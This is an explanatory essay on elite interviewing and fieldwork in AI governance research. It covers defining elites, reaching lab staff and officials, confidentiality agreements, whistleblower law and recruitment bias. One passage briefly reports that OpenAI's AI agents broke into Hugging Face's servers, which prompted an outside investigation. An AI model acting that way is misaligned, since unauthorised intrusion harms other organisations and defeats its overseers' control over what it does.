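# Elite interviews and qualitative fieldwork in AI governance research

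## What elite interviews and fieldwork are, and what they are used to find out

In elite interviewing, researchers question people whose position gives them influence over the decisions under study, or inside knowledge of them. Political scientists have long interviewed legislators, judges and heads of government. Researchers who study AI governance (the laws, company rules and international agreements that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence) interview officials, diplomats and the staff of AI companies. Some also do fieldwork, going to where the work happens and watching it. They use these methods because much of what they want to know never appears in public documents.

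In July 2025, for example, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology set up a committee to draft a national framework for AI governance. The framework came out that November as a set of non-binding guidelines. India had no AI regulator as of October 2026, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

According to the published text, the committee wrote guidelines instead of a law because it preferred light-touch rules that leave room for innovation. The text does not show whether a committee member proposed binding duties, who objected, whether companies had lobbied the ministry, or whether officials had ruled out legislation before the first meeting. Someone who sat on the committee could discuss all of this. If a member recalled that an early draft contained legal duties for developers, and that these disappeared after a meeting with industry, the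 researcher would know which draft to ask for, which dates to look at and whom to see next. The researcher would also have to consider whether the member remembers correctly or has some reason to blame industry.

### Elites, experts and the interview

A common definition of elites comes from the political scientist David Richards, who wrote in 1996 that they "hold, or have held, a privileged position in society" and so have probably influenced political outcomes more than ordinary members of the public. Tuncel uses this definition in *Elite Interviewing in Political Science* to review the discipline's journal articles. The words "or have held" matter in AI governance because they include researchers who have recently left AI companies.

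Lewis Anthony Dexter wrote the pioneering book on the method, *Elite and Specialized Interviewing*, in 1970. He defined elites as people in important or exposed positions who may need "VIP interviewing treatment" on the topics that relate to their importance or exposure. Solarino and Aguinis (2020), in *Challenges and Best-practice Recommendations for Designing and Conducting Interviews with Elite Informants*, list that definition beside fourteen others, a sign of how little agreement there is. Harvey (2010), in *Methodological approaches for interviewing elites*, cites Richards's complaint that Dexter said little about who counts as elite. Still, Dexter's definition is useful because it ties elite status to a topic. A company's head of security is an elite interviewee on how the company guards its models, but an ordinary member of the public on Indian data protection law.

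In *Conducting Intensive Interviews and Elite Interviews*, Hochschild (2009) defines an elite interviewee as anyone the researcher picks by name or position for a particular reason, whatever their social rank. Her examples include a foreman on an assembly line. This broad definition suits research on AI companies, where the engineer who ran a safety test may know more about a particular release than a director does.

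In an expert interview, by contrast, the researcher chooses people for their knowledge of a subject, and they may have had no part in any decision. One conversation can be both an elite and an expert interview. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewers spoke to current and former research scientists at frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They asked whether AI systems would automate AI research, which is a question for an expert. They also asked about deployment decisions and other organisational dynamics, where a scientist's position inside the company matters more.

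Most interviews of either sort are semi-structured, meaning the interviewer prepares a list of questions but may reorder them and follow up on unexpected answers.

In participant observation, the researcher collects evidence by being present in a process and often by taking part in it, for instance by joining a committee that writes technical standards and noting who proposes which wording. Observation catches things that people would never think to mention, but access is hard to get. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), a study of how people attack AI models on purpose to find their faults, relied on 22 interviews instead, partly because of this difficulty and partly because interviewers can ask people why they do what they do, while observers only see what they do.

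Process tracing is a way of explaining a single outcome. Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo (2024), in *Aligning Interviewing with Process Tracing*, describe it as documenting an unbroken chain of events, motivations, actions and reactions that produces the outcome. The researcher works out what traces each rival explanation should have left and then looks for them. Interviews can supply people's recollections of what happened, in what order, and why. They are also often the only source on backroom dealings, which seldom leave a written record.

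### Surveys, journalism and sworn testimony

A survey puts the same questions to many people, preferably a random sample, to estimate how common something is. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, has used surveys and interviews together. In a 2022–23 survey it ran with Boston Consulting Group and the business school INSEAD, around 40% of firms said that a lack of outside financing had limited their use of AI over the previous year. The OECD's *Findings from interviews with firms adopting artificial intelligence* reports on conversations with 15 senior staff responsible for AI. They attributed part of the problem to public funders judging grant applications one project at a time, when a firm's AI projects might pay off only as a group. The survey could have produced that explanation only if its designers had already thought of it, but 15 interviews cannot show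 how many of the firms in that 40% had this problem.

Hochschild warns against treating interviewees as a very small survey sample. She is discussing long interviews with ordinary citizens, but the warning applies even more to elites because, as Solarino and Aguinis note, a few of them hold information that the rest lack, and their answers deserve more weight. Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo make a similar point about process tracing. They compare two articles from the same political science journal, one based on over 600 interviews and one on 35, and argue that the first does not automatically provide stronger evidence. The strength of the evidence depends on whether the interviewees took part in the events or knew them closely.

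Elite interviewing is much closer to journalism. Hochschild likens its standards to journalists' rules of engagement, and Widner (2022), in *Descriptive Accuracy in Interview-Based Case Studies*, sees little difference in how good reporters and good social scientists think. An editor who doubts a reporter's draft, for example, is proposing a rival hypothesis. The differences are in procedure. A reporter can publish quickly with one good source and a confirming document, whereas academic interviewers normally obtain informed consent under an ethics board's rules, analyse the whole set of interviews by a stated method and explain how they found their interviewees. Tuncel's review found, however, that many published articles leave such details out.

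When people give sworn testimony, a court or parliamentary committee can often compel them to attend, they risk prosecution if they lie, and others in the room can challenge their answers. A research interviewee can decline the invitation, skip a question or distort the truth without legal consequences. But researchers can promise confidentiality, which may lead interviewees to reveal things that a company lawyer would keep out of a hearing. However, usually only the researchers can check a confidential interview, while anyone can check the transcript of a public hearing.

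### Who does this work in AI governance

University researchers do a good deal of this work. For *India's AI Governance Landscape*, Mehrotra and Hladikova (2026) interviewed 14 people for about an hour each, in English or Hindi, about how India's voluntary approach works in practice. They recruited participants by snowball sampling, in which one interviewee leads to the next. The officials and AI developers mostly liked the light-touch approach, while a doctor, an army officer and an academic wanted firmer rules in their own fields. The researchers concluded that people with more power over AI were more satisfied. The seven who were content with the approach (four in policy roles, three in AI development) help to shape AI, while five who saw serious gaps mostly have it applied to them.

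That is a plausible reading, but a sample of 14 people recruited by referral can only show a pattern within that sample. The two groups also differ less sharply than the conclusion suggests. A developer from the contented seven made one of the sharpest remarks about caste privilege in the AI sector, and two of the policy interviewees thought that standard measures of algorithmic fairness fail in Indian society. Mehrotra and Hladikova also explain that a farmer or a freelancer may have deep knowledge without the institutional position that makes someone an elite, but, oddly, their list of interviewees includes a farmer and a freelancer.

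Think tanks interview officials and executives to help develop recommendations. Carnegie Endowment (2024) drew on seventeen interviews with Indian officials, executives, lawyers, technologists and scholars, along with months of public and closed-door discussions, to propose a roadmap on AI regulation. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), the research organisation RAND and the company Irregular invited 30 experts and interviewed five, taking notes but making no recordings. They used the interviews for early scoping, to help draw up a preliminary list of 60 possible research projects. Five interviews would be too few to support a finding about the field.

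Governments and intergovernmental bodies run interviews themselves or bring in outside firms, as the OECD did with a consultancy. Some researchers come from inside the field. *Regulating Reality* (2025) reports interviews with ten policymakers in North America and Europe about AI-generated media, and its author, who works in AI, credits that background with making interviewees more open.

The labs also study themselves. OpenAI published *Research Acceleration: The View Inside OpenAI* in September 2026, and the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published a study the same year on measuring the pace of AI development inside frontier labs. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites both. A company has access to its own staff and records that outsiders are unlikely to get, but it has a stake in how the results look. Outside research lags behind. *What We Know about Responsible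 AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of 161 empirical studies, found that most concerned older kinds of machine learning. It called for research inside frontier labs and with the lawyers, policy staff and compliance officers who turn regulation into company practice.

### Informants, respondents and three kinds of claim

An interviewee can act as an informant, who reports facts about events or an organisation, and as a respondent, who reports their own views. Widner, whose programme at Princeton spent a decade interviewing public-sector reformers, makes the same distinction without using those labels. She treats the interviewee as both a source of facts about a process that outsiders cannot see and an object of research.

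The same statement can be strong evidence when the interviewee is treated as a respondent, whose own views are being studied, and weak when they are treated as an informant about events or other people. A law specialist in an Indian state government told Mehrotra and Hladikova that the national AI strategy aims to enable innovation and that "we're conscious of not creating regulatory bottlenecks". This is good evidence that a government lawyer defends the light-touch approach. It is weaker evidence of what the strategy's drafters had in mind, because the strategy is the central government's, and Mehrotra and Hladikova do not report whether the lawyer had any part in it. Widner recommends asking people how closely involved they were and how they learned what they report. Bias also matters differently in the two roles. An official who glosses over a quarrel is a poor informant about it, though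 the gloss may reveal a lot about how officials justify themselves.

Researchers publish three kinds of claims based on interviews, and each kind needs different evidence. The claims are about what interviewees believe, what an organisation does, and why somebody took a decision.

Interviews can be used to find out what the interviewees believe, such as the scientists' expectations about automated AI research. Here the transcript is most of the evidence, provided that the questions were not leading and the write-up includes the awkward answers. The researcher also needs some reason to think that people spoke for themselves. Harvey points out that senior managers get training in how to present their organisation, and it can be hard to get past the company line. Generalising from these scientists to scientists at frontier labs also requires knowing whom the interviewers approached and who declined.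 The date matters too, because these interviews took place in August and September 2025 and opinions about AI can shift a good deal in a year.

**What an organisation does.** *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) studies "shadow AI", the use of AI tools at work without the employer's approval, in organisations that own or run critical infrastructure. It argues that logs, surveys and incident data alone cannot reveal this use, and draws on interviews with executives and senior managers. Claims about what an organisation does need informants who were placed to see the practice, preferably several at different levels, and some check against records or direct observation. Executives are well placed to report company policy and what management has noticed, but they may only suspect habits that staff hide from management, and the interview questions asked about "observed or suspected" use. The interviews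 are therefore better evidence of how executives understand and handle shadow AI than of how common it is.

Findings about **why somebody made a decision** are the hardest to support. Mehrotra and Hladikova conclude that multinational companies often shape India's national AI strategy, and in ways that favour market expansion over local equity. Most of their evidence comes from three interviewees, none of whom held a government post. An academic pointed out that the strategy's acknowledgements include NVIDIA, Intel, IBM, McKinsey and Accenture. A think-tank researcher called the influence of the technology giants undeniable. A banker worried about his own sector's dependence on one software supplier, which is a separate issue from who shapes the national strategy. The acknowledgements show that the companies contributed something, but they would look the same if the companies had supplied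 a few case studies and changed nothing in the strategy.

To show influence, a researcher would need accounts from people who took part in the drafting, the order of events, and ideally drafts from before and after the companies gave their views. The researcher would also have to fairly consider the rival explanation that officials wanted light rules anyway. The state lawyer's remark fits that explanation at least as well. Mehrotra and Hladikova did interview a scientist in the Prime Minister's Office who advised on the national strategy, and a director general with experience carrying out AI policy. The paper quotes both on India's general approach and its cultural diversity, but not on what the companies had asked for.

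## How researchers reach lab staff, officials and diplomats

Researchers must find the people who drafted a strategy and persuade them to talk before they can ask what the companies wanted. Some of the most detailed accounts of how to do this come from outside AI. In *Creating elite encounters*, Teixeira and Bridge (2024) describe seeking interviews with senior executives of oil and gas companies working in British waters. The two researchers had few contacts in the industry, and the companies were used to hostile attention. A researcher who knows nobody at an AI company is in a similar position.

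One research team sorted companies into five categories and aimed to interview people from at least 20 of them in seven months. For each company they picked two or three possible interviewees, so that one refusal would not rule out the whole firm. They found names on company websites, in annual reports, on LinkedIn and in the trade press. Guessing email addresses from a company's usual format worked a few times, but most addresses came from commercial lookup sites. Requests through personal contacts mostly failed. Industry events helped them understand how people in the sector talk, though the most senior people often stayed away. Researchers who study AI companies can also use the author lists of technical papers, from which a reader can often work out who ran a particular safety test.

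The researchers' first email had a short paragraph about themselves, another about the project, and a third written for the recipient, perhaps mentioning an event that both had attended. If the recipient didn't reply, the researchers sent a shorter email about two weeks later. They asked for a "conversation" because outside universities the word "interview" makes people think of job applications or the police.

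In *Elite Interviewing as an In-Betweener*, Menzies, who used to run a think tank, describes interviewing 22 people about education policy in England, including former ministers, civil servants and advisers. He often contacted them by direct message on Twitter or WhatsApp, and asked people he knew to introduce him to those he didn't. He preferred to get some high-status interviewees early, since their names showed others that taking part was worthwhile, although the common advice is to begin with less important people and work upwards.

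### Gatekeepers, consent and terms

A gatekeeper is anyone who can stop a request before it reaches the interviewee, or forbid the interviewee to accept it. At a company, this may be an assistant, the press office or the legal team, and in a ministry it is usually a superior. Ma, Seidl and McNulty (2021) add in *Challenges and Practices of Interviewing Business Elites* that diary managers guard executives' time, and that an executive who has agreed to talk may still cut the meeting short.

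Teixeira and Bridge emailed executives directly to avoid public relations staff, who might brush them off. This makes sense with a chief executive, who can decide alone whether to talk, but it is riskier with a junior engineer, who may break a company rule by saying yes. Interviewees reached through the press office have permission to talk, but they are often well rehearsed and sometimes have a company minder on the call. The researcher has to decide whether a franker conversation is worth a risk that falls mostly on the interviewee.

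An ethics board will want to see how a university researcher obtains consent. Teixeira and Bridge send the information sheet and consent form after agreeing a date, because asking people to review documents first slows everything down. They also point out that ethics boards tend to assume elites face little danger, though interviewees in a contentious industry may feel quite exposed. With AI company staff, it seems better to say in the first email who pays for the research, who will see the recording and whether the interviewee's name will appear. Employees need to know these things to judge whether they can take the call.

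Confidentiality terms vary a lot. Menzies promised not to link comments publicly to names, and let people choose whether to appear on a list of interviewees. Most chose to appear, and one former minister was glad to have their legacy acknowledged. He often checked quotations with interviewees before using them, even anonymous ones. Such a list would be a bad idea for a study of six engineers at one company, because their managers could easily guess who had said what.

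A consent form sets out only what the researcher will do, and it does not free the interviewee from an employment contract or a secrecy law. A researcher who has followed every ethics rule may still be asking someone to breach that contract or break that law.

### Lab staff and their contracts

Staff at AI companies usually sign a confidentiality (non-disclosure) agreement, which forbids them to share the company's private information. Some have also signed a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids them to criticise the company, even using only public facts. Confidentiality agreements mainly limit what staff can report as informants, while non-disparagement agreements mainly limit what they can say as respondents about their own views.

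In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it or mention the promise. Those who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) report in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, refused even though he could have lost nearly $2 million. They report that the company backed down after the press coverage. OpenAI also said it was removing some of the harsher terms from its agreements.

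These agreements affect how much weight researchers can give interviews from before May 2024. A former employee who had signed one could not explain why they were declining an interview. One who gave an interview could praise the company but not criticise it, so their praise is weak evidence that they had no complaints.

In June 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but most of the risks that worried the signatories were not illegal. They asked companies to drop non-disparagement agreements and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.

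*What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, from the technology newsletter Platformer, was sympathetic to the signatories but noted how little detail they gave. The one specific complaint it cites from Kokotajlo, taken from a New York Times interview, is that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggested that the confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail. Another possible explanation is that the signatories had few specific incidents to report, and an outsider has no good way to tell which is right.

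Some lab staff now give their opinions openly. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*. Hubinger was speaking as a respondent, giving his own opinion. His post gives an interviewer good reason to ask Anthropic staff what they expect from AI, but less reason to think they will describe an unreleased model.

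OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said on 9 October 2026 that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Korbak said the company had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a case in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Balesni said the company had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking anything.

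In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI referred to a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described and promised to keep working with outside safety groups. In late October, twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI about the firings. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, the company had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The lawmakers asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a fireable offence, and wanted answers by 13 November.

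Those answers would help interviewers because OpenAI's public account does not make clear where it draws the line. If the company is right, staff who follow its rules on sensitive information have nothing to fear from a research interview, but if the researchers are right, even contact that is part of someone's job can get them into trouble. A cautious employee who can't tell which is true will probably decline an interview. Researchers may suggest Signal with disappearing messages to protect interviewees, but an employer who checks their phones can see the setting and may find it suspicious.

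### Whistleblower law and research interviews

Whistleblower laws protect people who report wrongdoing to certain recipients, and none of the three sets of rules most relevant to AI companies clearly covers a confidential conversation with a researcher.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting catastrophic risks or breaches of the law to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act. Developers also can't use contracts to prevent these reports. The law covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out many engineers. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed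 who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. A pending bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman working on federal AI legislation, as reported by Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

In the European Union, the AI Act extends the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive protects those who report inside their organisation or to a competent authority, and the European Commission has run an online tool for AI Act reports since November 2025. The directive also protects people who make information public if they meet stricter conditions, such as having reported to an authority that failed to act, or having reasonable grounds to believe that the breach is an imminent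 danger to the public. A confidential interview does not make anything public, at least until the researcher publishes. A lawyer might argue that later publication counts, but relying on that would be risky for an interviewee. The directive also covers only breaches of EU law, while researchers mostly ask about legal matters such as who argued for what.

The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which the Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced with colleagues from both parties in May 2025, is broader in one way. It would protect people who report a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, even if nobody has broken a law. That would address the complaint in the 2024 letter. But it would cover only reports made to regulators, the attorney general, law enforcement, Congress or people inside the company with the authority to act, so it would not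 protect someone who reported to METR or a university researcher.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* cites companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements as a reason for the bill. Under the bill, no contract could take away the right to report. An engineer who had signed a confidentiality agreement could therefore tell a congressional committee about a danger, but the agreement would still apply to an interview with a researcher.

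Grassley tried in late September to fast-track the bill by unanimous consent, but it had not passed by 5 November 2026 (Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026). It will lapse if it does not become law before this Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), so a new version would go before a Democratic-controlled Congress.

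### Officials in office and just out of it

Civil servants are often easier to identify than lab staff, but they generally need a superior's approval to talk about their work. They may also face criminal penalties for revealing secrets, and they don't all understand the rules the same way. One civil servant whom Menzies knew well said little in the interview and later explained that the civil service code had kept him from saying more. Another interviewee, who was under the same rules but less close to Menzies, set certain topics aside and spoke freely about the rest. A third person, whom Menzies had known for years, consulted a more experienced colleague and declined, fearing that an interview might break the Official Secrets Act.

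That last refusal was probably overcautious. The main offences in the UK's 1989 Act concern security and intelligence, defence, international relations and crime, but Menzies was asking about schools. Questions about AI policy can easily touch on security, defence or international relations, for instance when a government security institute tests whether a model is useful in cyberattacks. Researchers who study AI should therefore expect more of these refusals, and better justified ones. It may help to say in the invitation which subjects they will not ask about.

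People who have just left office can speak more freely because they no longer need a superior's permission. They also remember events well and may want to explain what they did, though they must still protect classified information. The opportunity may be brief. One former secretary of state told Menzies they would be "delighted" to take part, then cancelled after returning to government.

The newsletter Statecraft began as a series of exit interviews with civil servants who had recently left their posts. In *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, Santi Ruiz interviews Dean Ball, who had left the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy a couple of weeks earlier. Ball was the organising author of the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's 2025 roadmap for federal AI policy. He explained that his office had no formal power but "held the pen". When agencies' comments on the draft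 conflicted, whoever held the pen decided between them, and for most of the process that was Ball. He also said that a reorganisation of the National Security Council in late May 2025 moved almost all AI matters to him by default.

The Indian case lacked this kind of account, which gives a researcher a date, a change in who controlled the drafts, and a reason to ask other agencies which of their comments Ball rejected. Because he spoke on the record, those agencies can also dispute what he said. He would not name a former Statecraft guest who had advised him in private, and he did not want to detail the questions that the White House personnel office asks recruits. He also had good reason to be kind to people he had worked with until that month, and he described the White House as a congenial place with none of the turf wars he had seen at think tanks and universities. A researcher would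 also want to hear from someone who had left on worse terms.

### Diplomats and Chinese officials

Diplomats' names are often public, since UN bodies publish participant lists for many meetings, including those of the expert group on autonomous weapons. But diplomats act on instructions from home, and an unguarded remark about where their country might compromise can weaken its position in the next round of talks. They tend to speak more openly after a negotiation has ended. Many will want the researcher to leave out their country as well as their name, because a small delegation may have only one person who covers AI.

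Researchers often reach lab staff, officials and diplomats through an intermediary whom both sides trust, such as a retired ambassador or a university host. Informal dialogues are another route. In a Track 2 dialogue, academics and former officials from different countries meet without representing their governments, and in a Track 1.5 dialogue serving officials join them in a private capacity. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought Chinese and Western scientists together since 2023. Concordia AI, an organisation in Beijing, connects people who work on AI safety in China with their counterparts abroad.

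Dialogues on AI risk often follow the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but not reveal who said it or who else was there. Someone who attends a dialogue has not agreed to be part of a study, so it is better to ask them afterwards for a separate interview, with its own consent. The organisers also decide who attends, so a researcher who finds all their interviewees this way will mostly meet people who favour international cooperation.

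The personal risk can be much greater for Chinese interviewees. A revised counter-espionage law took effect in July 2023 and extended the definition of spying to documents and data that concern national security and interests, which could cover much of AI policy. In May 2023, state security officers raided offices of Capvision, a consultancy that arranged paid interviews with industry experts. Serving officials generally need permission to meet foreign researchers, and even an unexpected email from abroad may cause them trouble.

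Foreign researchers tend to speak to Chinese academics and think-tank staff, some of whom advise ministries or help to draft rules. These people can explain debates that outsiders misread. Unless they took part in a decision, though, they are expert interviewees with second-hand knowledge of what officials wanted. Leaving out their names may not protect them if only a handful of people could have known what they said, so researchers should sometimes not ask the question.

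### Insiders, outsiders and the cost of closeness

Researchers who write about interviewing distinguish insiders, who belong to the group they study, from outsiders, who don't. Menzies calls himself an "in-betweener" because he had worked with some of his interviewees for over a decade and had never met others. He had also never held an official post in Westminster, so he could not enter some inner circles.

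Many AI governance researchers have ties to the labs. Some have worked at one or hope to, and they may share friends and funders with the people they interview. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, has funded a lot of research on AI safety and governance. It also gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky later joined Anthropic.

Closeness to interviewees helps researchers get access and can also make their questions harder to dodge. One of Menzies's interviewees, a former political adviser, began by blaming two other people for a policy blunder. When Menzies asked why the government had not taken a different course, the adviser justified himself instead of answering. After Menzies shared his own memories of the time, the adviser conceded that the announcement had been a serious mistake, but blamed a minister and then the prime minister's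 office. When Menzies then recalled the mood among two of the ministers involved, the adviser blamed the opposition. An outsider could have learned some of this background through careful preparation, but would have found it harder to draw on memories of being in a room with those ministers.

Teixeira and Bridge had no such advantage and still built their study, mainly by emailing people directly. Outsiders can also ask basic questions that an insider might feel silly asking. When Menzies worked abroad, he played the "clueless foreigner" and asked people to explain things from first principles.

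The argument against closeness is that researchers go easy on people whose goodwill they need. Menzies admits that in-betweeners may be especially tempted to appear to be on the interviewee's side because their own standing is less secure, and that status has material consequences for anyone still working in the field. A researcher who wants a job at a lab, or whose next study depends on the same ten contacts, has reason to leave some questions out. The usual defence is that a trusted interviewer gets franker answers, which may well be true of the questions they ask. But a reader of the transcript who could spot an evasive answer will not notice a question the interviewer decided not to ask.

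Ruiz told his readers at the start that he and Ball are friends who once played on the same trivia team. He pressed Ball on one awkward subject, a report that the commerce secretary was personally approving contracts worth over $100,000, which had left more than 200 contracts waiting at the US weather and oceans agency. When Ball answered that the president was not a micromanager, Ruiz pointed out that the bottlenecks were several levels further down, and Ball accepted that this style of management could cause them. The friendship did not prevent a hard question, but the question was about another department's management, not Ball's own work on the Action Plan.

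Disclosing the connection, as Ruiz did, lets readers look for questions the interviewer didn't ask. It takes little effort, and researchers who study AI companies could also disclose their funders and past employers. A colleague with no ties to the company could draft some of the questions or sit in on the interview, although a nervous interviewee may say less with a stranger present.

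## Who agrees to talk, and how that can bias a finding

Most interview invitations fail, however well the researcher writes them. This can bias a finding if the people who decline hold different opinions from those who accept, and in AI governance there are good reasons to suspect they do. For example, a lab employee who worries about the company's products may be more willing than their colleagues to talk to an outsider, or more afraid to.

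### Choosing whom to invite

Researchers who interview elites nearly always use purposive sampling, which means choosing people for their role or knowledge. Choosing people at random would let them calculate how far the sample's answers are likely to stray from the whole population's, but it requires a list of everyone in that population. Nobody outside OpenAI has a full list of the people who work on its safety tests, and ministries don't usually publish the names of every official who commented on a draft.

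Even a complete list of employees would not help much when the question concerns one decision. Suppose six of a company's 3,000 employees decided to release a model. A researcher who interviewed 50 employees at random would have about a 90% chance of missing all six. Refusals are also a problem, because people are invited at random but choose whether to take part. If six out of seven decline, the researcher is left with a self-selected group.

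Mohammadi, König and Zimmermann (2025), in *Multi-layered sampling strategy for qualitative interviews*, propose a systematic approach to purposive sampling for expert and elite interviews, drawing on their own interviews with experts who review applications to the European Research Council. Unlike those reviewers, people who influence AI policy don't form a group with definite members, so each researcher has to decide who belongs.

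A person's job title can be a poor guide to what they know. Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo give the example of Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington during the Cuban Missile Crisis. He had no part in the highest-level discussions and learned of the missiles only after the Americans had found them, though his post makes him seem an obvious person to ask why Moscow put them in Cuba. A lab's head of public policy may likewise have no part in the company's decision to release a model.

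Snowball sampling helps with this, because insiders know who was involved. An introduction from a colleague also makes a nervous person more likely to accept. But people tend to recommend those they know and get on with, who often think as they do. They may never mention someone who has fallen out with the team or who works alone.

### Twenty-five interviews from 182 invitations

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) describe their recruitment for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* in enough detail for a reader to work out how it might have shaped the results. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25, including current and former lab scientists, for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025.

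The team found seven of the 25 interviewees through their published work. They searched Google Scholar for phrases such as "recursive self-improvement" (AI systems improving AI systems) and "intelligence explosion" (a runaway version of the same process). They then wrote to authors who had introduced new ways to automate research or argued for or against an explosion. Eight more interviewees came from workshops at two large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, including one on models that improve themselves without human supervision.

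The other ten came through referrals and through contacts from MATS, a Berkeley programme that trains AI safety researchers and funded the study. Snowball sampling tends to recruit like-minded people, so the team asked participants to suggest people who might disagree with them.

Seven participants worked at frontier labs, which the study defines as xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and four had previously worked at one. Nine were academics, from PhD students to professors. Two worked at other big technology companies, two worked for non-profits, and one had founded a startup.

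Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 transcripts, was that it would make every other danger arrive faster. In 17 transcripts, participants feared that regulators and human understanding would fall behind. Only two people clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, although participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth in 16 transcripts.

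Participants disagreed about red lines, meaning limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if an AI system crosses them. Five clearly preferred transparency measures, such as mandatory reporting.

According to the study's abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research systems for their own use. But in the detailed results, half of the 20 people who gave a clear answer expected labs to keep such systems internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on circumstances.

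Most of the researchers from frontier labs thought there was a fairly clear path to automated AI research, while the academics' views were more spread out and several saw major obstacles. (Field and colleagues sorted participants into these categories with the help of the AI model Claude.) All the participants from frontier labs said people there regularly discussed the subject, and they described leaders encouraging this. One PhD student said academics who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

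This split has at least two possible explanations. Working in a lab may change people's minds, because they see the technology improve at close range. Or people who already expect rapid progress may be more likely to join a lab, as some participants suggested. The four former lab researchers had mixed views, which fits either explanation. People with doubts may be more likely to leave, or they may develop doubts after leaving.

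The recruitment could also have widened the split. Published critics of the intelligence explosion are probably more often academics than lab staff, so the literature search was better at finding sceptical academics than sceptical engineers at OpenAI. Field and colleagues don't report how many academics and how many lab staff they invited, or how many invitations they sent by each route, so readers can't compare the acceptance rates.

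### What the silent invitees might think

Of the 182 people invited, 157 gave no interview, and 20 of those who did named automated AI research as a top risk. Based on the interviews alone, the share of all invitees who hold that view could be anywhere from 11% (20 of 182), if none of the 157 agree, to 97% (177 of 182), if all of them do.

Both extremes are far-fetched, but they show how much the 80% figure depends on an assumption about people who were not interviewed. It is more useful to ask how much acceptance rates would have to differ between people who held the view and people who did not for the finding to be badly wrong. Among participants, the odds of naming the risk were 20 to 5, or 4 to 1. Those odds equal the odds among all invitees multiplied by the ratio of the first group's acceptance rate to the second's. If people who held the view were twice as likely to accept, the odds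 among all invitees would be 2 to 1, or 67%.

For the true share to be half, people who held the view must have been four times as likely to accept as those who didn't. In that case, 20 of the 91 invitees who held the view (22%) would have accepted, compared with 5 of the 91 who didn't (about 5%). This is possible, but it is a large gap between people who mostly work on related subjects. It seems reasonable to believe that most invitees shared the concern, but saying that 80% did would be too precise.

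The gap in acceptance rates doesn't have to be that large to turn a minority of staff into a majority of interviewees. Suppose that 30% of a lab's staff are worried about the company's safety practices, and a researcher invites 200 staff at random, of whom 60 are worried and 140 are not. If a quarter of the worried staff accept but only a tenth of the others do, the researcher interviews 15 worried people and 14 others, so about 52% of the interviewees are worried.

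Nobody in this example lied, and the researcher chose the invitees at random. Inviting 2,000 people instead of 200 would make the study look more reliable, but it would produce 290 interviews and the same wrong figure of 52%.

The bias could also run the other way. If the worried staff accepted at 10% because they feared for their jobs, and the rest accepted at 25%, the researcher would interview 6 worried people and 35 others, so only about 15% of the sample would seem worried. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026, this may be the more realistic case at some companies.

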